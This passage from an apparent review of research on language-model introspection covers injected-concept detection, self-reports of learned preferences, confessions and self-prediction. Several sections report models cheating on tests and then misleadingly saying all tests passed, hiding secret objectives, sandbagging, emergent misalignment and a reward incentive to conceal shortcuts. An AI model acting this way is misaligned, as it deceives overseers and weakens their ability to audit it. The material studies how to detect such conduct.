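In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. They used LoRA, which can change how the model processes an injection. Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8.1 per cent of injections. After training, Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5 per cent and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of trials, while the weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 per cent. No model falsely claimed to detect an injection on unaltered inputs in this test.

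The training transferred to new concepts, but not to every kind of vector. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B with vectors of equal size made in different ways. Similarity is 1 when a vector points in the same direction as the kind used in training and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity to training vectors | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Same method as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
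| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Main direction of variation | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The trained model therefore detects a family of injected vectors rather than disturbances in general, partly because its training data included random noise as a separate condition, which it learned to reject. In another test, it correctly rejected random vectors 94 per cent of the time.

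This training also damaged the models' other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on grade-school mathematics. Applying 90 per cent of the weight changes kept detection at 100 per cent and raised these scores to 58.0 and 33.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 per cent when there was no injection.

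Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it either. When Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed Gemma 2 9B towards specific wrong answers, the model gave those answers 39.6 per cent of the time after training, up from 14.1 per cent before. This is partly because strong injections made untrained models write nonsense, while the trained models wrote fluent wrong answers.

### Training a model to locate an injection

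Small models need a different test. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" to any question. The shift towards "yes" was almost identical whether they asked about an injected thought or whether people can breathe underwater, with a correlation of 0.999. So they asked models which of ten sentences contained the injection, and trained them to give the right number.

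Training raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, averaged over a range of layers and strengths. Chance is 10 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter version improved only from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent, but before training it had already reached 100 per cent at its best combination of layer and strength. For the larger model, training seems to have made an existing ability work in more settings.

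The researchers also report that the training transferred to a task it hadn't covered, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent with a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept. Before training, the model chose the weaker injection about 70 per cent of the time, and afterwards it scored close to chance, which is 50 per cent. Training removed a bias towards the wrong answer, which is much weaker evidence of a general skill than the 22-point gain suggests. The larger models were still below 50 per cent on average.

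In both tasks, the model is told that there is an injection and has to choose a sentence, so neither task can measure the false-positive rate. A model that scored perfectly on both might still report injections when there were none.

### Learning to report a direction from examples

Researchers can also test a model's reports about activations they haven't altered. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to influence it. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to where the activations for each sentence fell along that direction. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its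 weights.

The sentences described moral and immoral actions. Llama-3.1-8B learned fastest when the labels came from the direction in its activations that best separated the two. It did fairly well with directions that accounted for much of the variation in its activations, but worse with those that accounted for little. The model always fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report on only a small part of their internal activity.

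Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model that recognises the labels as "moral" and "immoral" can classify a new sentence by its meaning, without using information about its activations. To test this, they fitted a direction to randomly reassigned moral labels. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For directions based on variation, a simple classifier given only the input's word representations predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

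These controls seriously weaken the neurofeedback result. They also explain why some directions are easier to report, since those probably correspond more closely to properties of the text. Concept injection avoids this problem by keeping the text the same.

### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

Even when the text stays the same, a model might detect only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Its wrong answers were "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If the model could identify the injected concept approximately, we would expect its wrong answers to be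 related to that concept.

When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the model named the concept correctly much less often. Many correct answers may therefore occur because the vector makes the concept's name more probable as the model writes. This fits the finding that detection and naming depend on mostly different parts of the model in Gemma.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can detect which concept was injected. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had used. With the helpful document in the prompt, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information, out of the about 3.2 needed to identify the concept perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection can still make the concept's name more probable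 later, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected.

Their controls also show that the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At a layer where the first-person question worked better, injection still led Qwen to say in 29 per cent of replies that it felt as though it had hands. It reported the injection more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some genuine detection remains. Neither model falsely reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

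Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection. They compare it to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

### Anomaly or introspection

Singh and colleagues think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. In their view, a report shows introspection only if it uses information that isn't available in the input and comes from a representation of the model's own state. Concept injection meets the first requirement but may not meet the second, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would also detect injections.

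One experiment tested whether models can distinguish an injected thought from other unusual states. Some trials altered the prompt instead of the activations, telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often answered "injection" in these trials.

That mistake is hard to interpret because neither option describes what happened. A version with a third option, for a manipulated prompt, provides stronger evidence. Llama was near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". These results support the view that the models detect a general irregularity, though Singh and colleagues accept that training could probably teach models to tell the two cases apart.

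Models that process images can also mistake the source of an injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model shown a plain grey image correctly reported the concept as a thought in 34.7 per cent of trials. When it could use information from a real photograph in at least its first 25 layers, it did so in less than 3 per cent of trials, and instead reported seeing the concept in the picture in 69 to 77 per cent.

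Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change in its activations is introspecting if its report depends on the change, the influence is internal, and the answer isn't a direct translation of the injected concept. They asked three models which of ten words, if any, had received an injection, and used only the first token of each answer so that the model couldn't read its own reply.

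The models chose the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials and wrongly chose a word in 11 to 37 per cent of ordinary ones. These scores are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the success.

Zou and colleagues also found separate mechanisms for reporting a change and for reporting its location. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, affected whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer affected which position it chose. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different word, the model usually reported that word instead.

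The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on more than a tendency to say the injected word, but it doesn't show that the model represents the change as a fact about itself. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Lindsey, like Zou and colleagues, asks whether an internal state causes an accurate report in the right way, while Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents that state.

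### Does training produce a real reading of the state?

Detecting an injection is useful for finding out whether someone has tampered with a model, but it doesn't show that the model can report the states it produces in normal use. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested both abilities with signals they could measure exactly, such as the activation of a single neuron. They trained models to report the signal's value, then tested the reports on natural values and on values they had substituted while the model ran.

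| Reports of natural values | Reports of substituted values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The model uses clues that usually go with the value |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects the intervention but doesn't read its normal state |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report follows the signal itself |

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly produced the pattern in the top row. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activation from other information, and in the later layers their reports of substituted values were often no better than chance. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. It is a serious problem for any training based only on accurate reports, because the reports can seem very accurate until someone changes the state.

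Their remedy was to include substituted values in the training. The loss was

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{substituted}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}},$$

where $w$ balances the errors on natural and substituted values, and the last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Reports of substituted values improved greatly, and reports of natural values stayed accurate. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where clues that merely go with the value are less reliable. The ability transferred to new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered.

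By this standard, the bias vector, *Steering Awareness* and Introspection Fine-Tuning provide only half of the evidence. All three tested trained models on states that a researcher had injected, so they show grounded detection but don't show that a model can read a natural state. They are also weak evidence about a model's reports of its preferences or learned behaviour, because those reports concern states that training produced. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) proposes a different name for trained reports of internal states, "proprioception", after the sense by which people know where their limbs are.

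## Reporting one's own decision rules, learned behaviour and misconduct

Users are more likely to ask why a model recommended one loan over another, what it learned from fine-tuning, or whether it took a shortcut on a task than to ask about a neuron's activation, which few of them need to know. The model's answers to these questions are harder to check than its reports about an injected concept, because usually nobody knows the true answer.

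### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got round this problem by teaching models decision rules that they had generated at random. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing an apartment. The two options always differ on five attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character picks the option with the higher score,

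$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.

In one prompt, the model chooses a central vacuum system on behalf of Jason Bourne, a fictional spy. The attribute values below come from that prompt, but the weights and scaled differences are made up for illustration.

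| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Scaled difference, A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.66 | −40 | 26.4 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 0.15 | 70 | 10.5 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 0.35 | −60 | −21.0 |
| Filtration (per cent) | 97 | 95 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |

The contributions add up to 25.9, which is above zero, so the character picks option A. He likes noise and dislikes strong suction, so common sense about vacuum cleaners would not help a model guess his weights.

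In a separate conversation, the model gets a similar pair of options but has to report how heavily it weighs each attribute instead of giving its choice. An accurate report would be close to −40, 70, 20, −60 and 10. The prompt doesn't include the model's earlier choices, so the model can't work out these numbers from them.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights each model was really using from 5,000 new choices, then compared them with the reports. They also fine-tuned the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested both versions on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never trained on. These are the correlations between reported and actual weights:

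| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Taught preferences, after training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untaught preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation anyone has found in people at about 0.80. To check for guesswork, they also asked the original models, which had not trained on any choices, to report weights for the first 100 characters. Those reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used.

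The result for untaught preferences matters most, partly because it rules out another explanation for accurate self-reports. Fine-tuning a model on choices might also teach it to describe itself in a matching way, so that the choice and the report are two separate habits. This can't explain the results for the new characters, because nobody trained those preferences in. Untaught preferences are also closer to the decisions that developers would want a model to explain, most of which don't follow a rule that an experimenter installed.

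But the evidence for self-knowledge is weaker there, because the weights are no longer random. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, its choice reflects common sense about cereals, and so might its report. Training on reports could also help by clarifying the scale. Suppose a model prefers cheaper options, so its weight for price is −80, but it reports 80 because price is important. A few dozen correct examples would teach it that the sign shows the direction of the preference, which would raise the correlation on every kind of decision without improving its self-knowledge. A useful control would check whether GPT-4o's reports match GPT-4o-mini's untaught weights as well as they match GPT-4o's own.

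### Accurate reports can arrive late

Training on choices alone can eventually produce very accurate reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same task with Qwen3-32B and tested it at several points during training:

| Checkpoint | Correlation of weights in use with target weights | Correlation of reports with weights in use |
|---|---|---|
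| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had mostly learned to choose correctly by the first checkpoint, but its reports became accurate only later. No loss or reward applied to the reports, so their accuracy is a by-product signal. Someone who tested the model only at the first checkpoint would have concluded that it needed training on reports. Perhaps GPT-4o's reports would also have improved with more training on choices, though the two models may differ.

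Atkinson and colleagues think the delay depends on where the model stores its preferences. A model's layers run in order, so a layer can't use information added by a later one. If the parts that turn preferences into words are in the middle of the network, preferences stored after them can affect the choice but not the report. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned weights layer by layer, the later checkpoint's behaviour changed five or six layers earlier than the first checkpoint's, which suggests the preferences had moved to earlier layers.

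They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with one adapter in each pair on the earlier checkpoint and the other on the later one, and measured how much every layer contributed to choices and to reports. Reports depended most on layer 38, whether or not they were accurate. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the models with inaccurate reports. This difference might let an auditor identify trustworthy reports without knowing the truth. However, every accurate model used the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one used the earlier checkpoint, so longer training in general could explain the difference.

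Atkinson and colleagues provide better evidence by directly varying which layers they trained in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 40 layers. The model's reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

The late jump may not be typical. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights they used. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters came to report its weights accurately without the long delay.

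### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

Models can also describe broader tendencies that they learned from examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Lindsey recounts that a model trained to take risks with lotteries called itself "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that another, trained to write code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

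*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models, using the smallest possible LoRA on a single layer. The risk-taking model described itself correctly in all its answers, and the model trained to write insecure code did so in 85 per cent. In the third experiment, the model had learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. It identified the word in 66 per cent of answers for "ring" and 56 per cent for "spring".

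A single vector added to the original model's activations had almost the same effect as the fine-tuning. This suggests a simple explanation for some of these reports. A vector that makes ideas of risk more prominent could lead a model to pick the risky lottery and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, even if it didn't examine its own tendencies. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code were almost unrelated, and each had little effect on reports about the other behaviour, so the experiments provide no sign of a general ability to report on oneself.

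This explanation doesn't work as well for the preference experiments, where the models learned 500 different weights. A general push towards one idea couldn't produce all of those numbers.

If the explanation is right, self-description should fail when training makes the relevant words less likely. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found an example. He trained Llama-3.1-8B to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes, and then asked which ingredients it would avoid:

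| Measure | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists without any of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it named as avoided, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Lists of what a chef would use that included a banned ingredient | 93% | 36% | 14% |

To report that it avoids garlic, the model has to write "garlic", which the training discouraged. The last row supports this explanation, because the model also stopped mentioning the ingredients when asked what someone else would use. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the 900 training recipes didn't help. This is one small model and one kind of rule, but developers often train models to avoid things, and asking them to list what they avoid may be a poor way to audit that training.

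A model's self-descriptions can also change with its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of wrong answers makes a model behave harmfully in general. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings fell after further training reversed the misalignment. A low rating is still weak evidence that a model is safe, because self-ratings would fail to reveal harmful behaviour in a model that had learned to hide it.

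### Training one adapter on many models

Untrained self-description is too unreliable for an audit. In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that fewer than 10 per cent of answers described the behaviour that fine-tuning had put into the model. Their remedy is a single LoRA adapter that an auditor can attach to any fine-tuned version of the same original model. They trained it in four steps:

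1. They fine-tuned many copies of one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, to have a different known behaviour each. One copy plays down fire risks, and another adds errors when asked to fix spelling. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories.
2. They wrote a short first-person description of each behaviour.
3. They attached the same adapter to different copies in turn, and trained it to make each copy give its own description.
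4. They collected the adapter's answers on copies they had held back, scored them against the true descriptions, and used DPO to favour accurate answers over inaccurate ones.

The loss in the third step is

$$L(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y_i \mid x)\right],$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the fine-tuning that produced behaviour $i$, $A$ is the adapter, $x$ is a general question about the model's habits and $y_i$ is the correct description. Training changes only $A$, which is the same for every copy, so the information about a particular copy's new behaviour has to come from $\Delta_i$.

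The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and training that discourages them from disclosing those behaviours. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. To simulate an attack through a fine-tuning service, the researchers also trained nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests. With the adapter, seven of the nine reported the loss of their safeguards, but none mentioned the encryption. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model. It reported 16 of these with the adapter and two without it, but never described the goal that connected them.

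These success rates don't penalise false reports. The investigator makes ten guesses about each AuditBench model and succeeds if any is right. The test with encrypted requests allows five guesses. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often produces false positives, mostly behaviours from its own training set. The problem is worst on the original model, which has none of the trained-in behaviours.

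Their test on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, shows how much this matters. Two models built to sandbag claimed to do so in 33.0 per cent of answers, while comparable models that didn't sandbag made the same claim in 15.8 per cent. Suppose one model in 100 really sandbags. After a single such claim, the probability that the model is a sandbagger is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.330}{0.01 \times 0.330 + 0.99 \times 0.158} \approx 0.02.$$

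The claim doubles the probability but leaves it very low. The details were also wrong. A typical answer described a behaviour from the adapter's training set, in which the model fails questions on current events unless it receives a password. The adapter is therefore more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for deciding whether a model is safe.

Much of the information seems to be available before the adapter is trained. For a 14-billion-parameter model, a minimal LoRA on one layer achieved 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance, and adding a single fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. This resembles the bias vector's effect on detecting injected concepts. But the adapter is better at reporting what changed than at describing a model as a whole. It described a behaviour in 22 to 26 per cent of answers when fine-tuning had added it, but in only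 8 to 10 per cent when the original model already had it.

### Admitting misconduct

When models cheat, they often leave it out of their reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written requirements. Some models broke the requirements to pass the test, then reported that all the tests passed, which was true but misleading. Three models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 72 of them (27 per cent).

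In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), the model gives its answer, then writes a separate account of how it behaved. The reward for an honest account doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. An example shows why the two rewards have to be separate. Suppose a program that passes its tests earns one point, an account that a judge accepts as honest earns another, and the judge spots a hidden shortcut 40 per cent of the time.

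| What the model does | Task point lost if the judge learns of the shortcut | Task point kept in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | 2 |
| Cheats and hides it | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Fails honestly and reports it | 1 | 1 |

A model earns more by hiding a shortcut if admitting it can lower the task reward. Rewarding confessions separately removes this incentive, so admitting the shortcut earns more whenever the judge has any chance of spotting it. But the separate reward does nothing to discourage cheating, since a model that cheats and confesses still earns more than one that fails honestly. Developers can therefore use confessions to monitor misconduct, but they need another method to prevent it.

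*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the confession method as having a low false-negative rate, meaning the trained model seldom failed to admit misbehaviour. A model that confessed after every answer would also have a low rate, so the figure is useful only with the rate of false confessions. Even a sincere confession would omit any mistake the model has no information about.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, show that training can have a large effect on admissions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of them, and in all of them it replied honestly when asked whether its answer was true. They then gave the model longer tasks with instructions it was told not to reveal, such as to book only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more.

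Before the training, the model never admitted to a secret objective. Afterwards, its answers to a direct question identified the cases with a secret objective with a score of 0.98 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In a longer interrogation, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. It remained just as capable of carrying out the secret objectives.

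The secret objective was in the prompt throughout, so the training made the model more willing to reveal information it already had. The model also admitted to objectives whether or not it had achieved them, so its reports followed the instructions rather than its conduct. Training on admissions is very useful against lying, but this result doesn't show that it would help a model report a habit stored in its weights.

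Both methods have possible drawbacks. Li and colleagues deliberately trained the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. Training the same weights to do a task and to confess could also make the model worse at the task. Split Personality Training avoids this by training honest reporting into a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model does its normal work.

### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

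A model's accurate report about itself doesn't necessarily come from self-knowledge, because another model might have given the same report. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2025), using models that are now old. In a typical question, the model had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would answer "Togo", the right prediction is "o".

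Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour, and trained other models on facts about that model's behaviour. On new types of question, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable.

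In another test, further fine-tuning that included no questions about the model itself changed GPT-4o's behaviour. The model's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it was not just repeating facts from the earlier training.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding that models have no advantage in predicting whether their own answers are right. The second letter of an answer depends only on the model, but whether the answer is right also depends on the world. On one task, Llama's predictions also matched how often it gave each answer much better than GPT-4o's predictions did, even though both had trained only on the most likely answer. A model may therefore have special access to its own probabilities but not to its errors.

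Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by working out its answer internally and then extracting the property it was asked about. Singh and colleagues accept that this would use information other models lack, but they don't count it as introspection in their strong sense, since the model need not represent anything about its own states. Binder and colleagues' models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, and the training brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge.

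More recent models show some of this advantage without such training. In *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), models predicted a particular word of their own answer, predicted their choice in an ethical dilemma, identified which of several prompts had produced one of their responses, and guessed a secret word from clues they had written. On average, they did better on their own outputs than other models did, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The secret-word task contributes little, since nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on it.

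On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues interpret this as the model having access to its longer-term behaviour. A simpler possibility is that asking for a prediction makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. They interpret a change they found in a Qwen model's attention the same way. Asking what a careful person would choose might bring the model's answers just as close to its eventual choices.

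They also suggest how self-prediction could arise without training for it. They taught Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with random words, then asked it what its first word would be. It learned to predict the words, although it was never trained to answer questions about its first word. But the prompt included the original question, and the researchers restricted the output to the 50 possible words, so a model that had only learned to produce a certain word after a certain question would do well without any information about itself.

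Predicting how often a model will do something is a different problem, and more relevant to safety. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models lied under pressure, misused tools or gave in when a user challenged a correct answer, among other behaviours. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates in different situations:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
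|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves and shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

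Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The correlation for self-reports from a description was between −0.11 and 0.08 even in the three tests where the models differed most, so similar behaviour across models doesn't explain the result. The frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had no detectable advantage in self-knowledge. Asking about "you" did clearly lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

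The difference from Binder and colleagues' result makes sense if models predict themselves by working out an answer internally. That can work for the next few words, but a model can't run hundreds of long conversations internally and count how many end badly, so it has to rely on general knowledge about AI systems. Such knowledge could also explain some of the accuracy in reports of untaught preferences.

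In Blandfort and Pawar's study, training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its self-reports, but only for the behaviour the training covered. The training also changed that behaviour, so the model's reports partly described how it had behaved before training. A removable adapter avoids this problem because the modified copy produces the reports and the original model's behaviour is unchanged.

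### When the judge can't check the report

How well rewards improve a model's self-reports depends on how well the judge can tell which reports are true. Suppose a model recommends a loan because it came first in the list. Saying "it has the lowest fees" would be a false explanation, but it sounds more reasonable than "it came first". A judge who sees only the conversation may give the false explanation a higher reward, and training will then make such explanations more common.

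Let $c$ be the share of reports that the judge can check against the truth. A checked report earns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. When the judge can't check, a true account earns $u_T$ on average and the most convincing false one earns $u_F$. The true account earns more if

$$c > (1-c)(u_F - u_T).$$

If the true account earns 0.5 and the false one 0.9, the judge has to check about 29 per cent of reports for the true account to earn as much on average. If the judge checks only 10 per cent, the false account earns 0.81 on average and the true one 0.55. Random checks could therefore keep reports truthful without covering all of them. But if the model can tell which reports the judge is able to check, it earns the most by being truthful in those cases and merely plausible in the others.

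Shenoy and colleagues could check every report because they had installed the behaviours themselves. Their DPO stage raised the rate of correct descriptions, and they suggest it probably did so by teaching the adapter to prefer accurate reports to plausible inventions. However, their scoring was lenient towards vague answers. For a model that gave overlong responses, the scoring instructions awarded 8 out of 10 to the report "I have issues with response length". Any answer that scored at least 7 could serve as the preferred one in training, so training could favour a description that omitted whether the responses were too long or too short.

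Outside such experiments, the judge rarely knows the true cause of a model's behaviour. Models' flattering self-descriptions make this worse, since a judge with ordinary expectations of an AI assistant may find them convincing. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model with a judge who knows the truth and another with a judge who sees only the conversation. They could then change the real cause of a decision, for example by reordering the list of loans, and see which copy's explanation changed with it.

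## Noticing and correcting mistakes while reasoning

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with a phrase such as "Wait, let me check". The phrase may show that the model has detected a problem, or it may be a stylistic habit that would appear just as often in correct work. The behaviour could come from pretraining on text in which people correct themselves, from reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, or from training that directly targets checking.

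### When a check helps

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. The revisions did not improve accuracy and often lowered it. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used a method called SCoRe to train models to correct themselves. The model answers each problem twice, and the reinforcement learning reward includes a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

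Both studies tested a separate round of revision, on models that did not reason at length. Current reasoning models check and revise within a single response, often after reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. The claim that models can't correct their reasoning without outside help is therefore out of date, but a correction doesn't by itself show good monitoring.

Suppose a model's first solution is right with probability $a$. It flags wrong solutions at a rate $h$ and right ones at a rate $f$, and reworks whatever it flags. If reworking repairs a wrong solution with probability $r$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$, checking changes accuracy by

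$$(1-a)\,h\,r - a\,f\,d.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, the results are:

| First solutions right | Wrong solutions flagged | Right solutions flagged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10% | +4.8 points |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | −0.3 points |

The model in the middle row flags half of its solutions at random. It would write "Wait" far more often than the model in the top row, but its flags are unrelated to its errors. In the bottom row, a model that is usually right does slightly worse with the same checking skill that helped a weaker model, because it wrongly flags some of its many correct solutions. Such false alarms may explain some of the losses that Huang and colleagues found.

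The formula also shows how a correctness-only reward can train monitoring as a by-product. A confidence rating given after the answer doesn't affect this reward, but a check during the reasoning can, because it can change the answer. A model therefore gets more reward if it flags wrong solutions more often than right ones. Better first attempts or repairs also increase the reward, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model's flags have become more reliable.

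### Correction during pretraining

The Chinese company DeepSeek described reflection as a product of reinforcement learning when it released its reasoning model R1 in 2025. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI examined whether it began earlier, during pre-training. They tested 40 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

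For each problem, the researchers took a correct chain of reasoning and had a stronger model introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer. They gave a checkpoint the question and the faulty reasoning, added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. In a second version of the test, the faulty reasoning came from the checkpoint's own failed attempt.

The behaviour appeared very early. A 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on only 38 billion tokens objected that 42.6 "is not a whole number" and started to work through the problem again. With planted errors, the checkpoints gave at least one right answer in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set. With their own errors, they did so in 154. One success among hundreds or thousands of problems is a low bar, so the trend over training is more informative. The table shows how strongly two measures correlated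 with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining:

| Question set | Planted errors: right answers | Planted errors: mentions of a mistake | Own errors: right answers | Own errors: mentions of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
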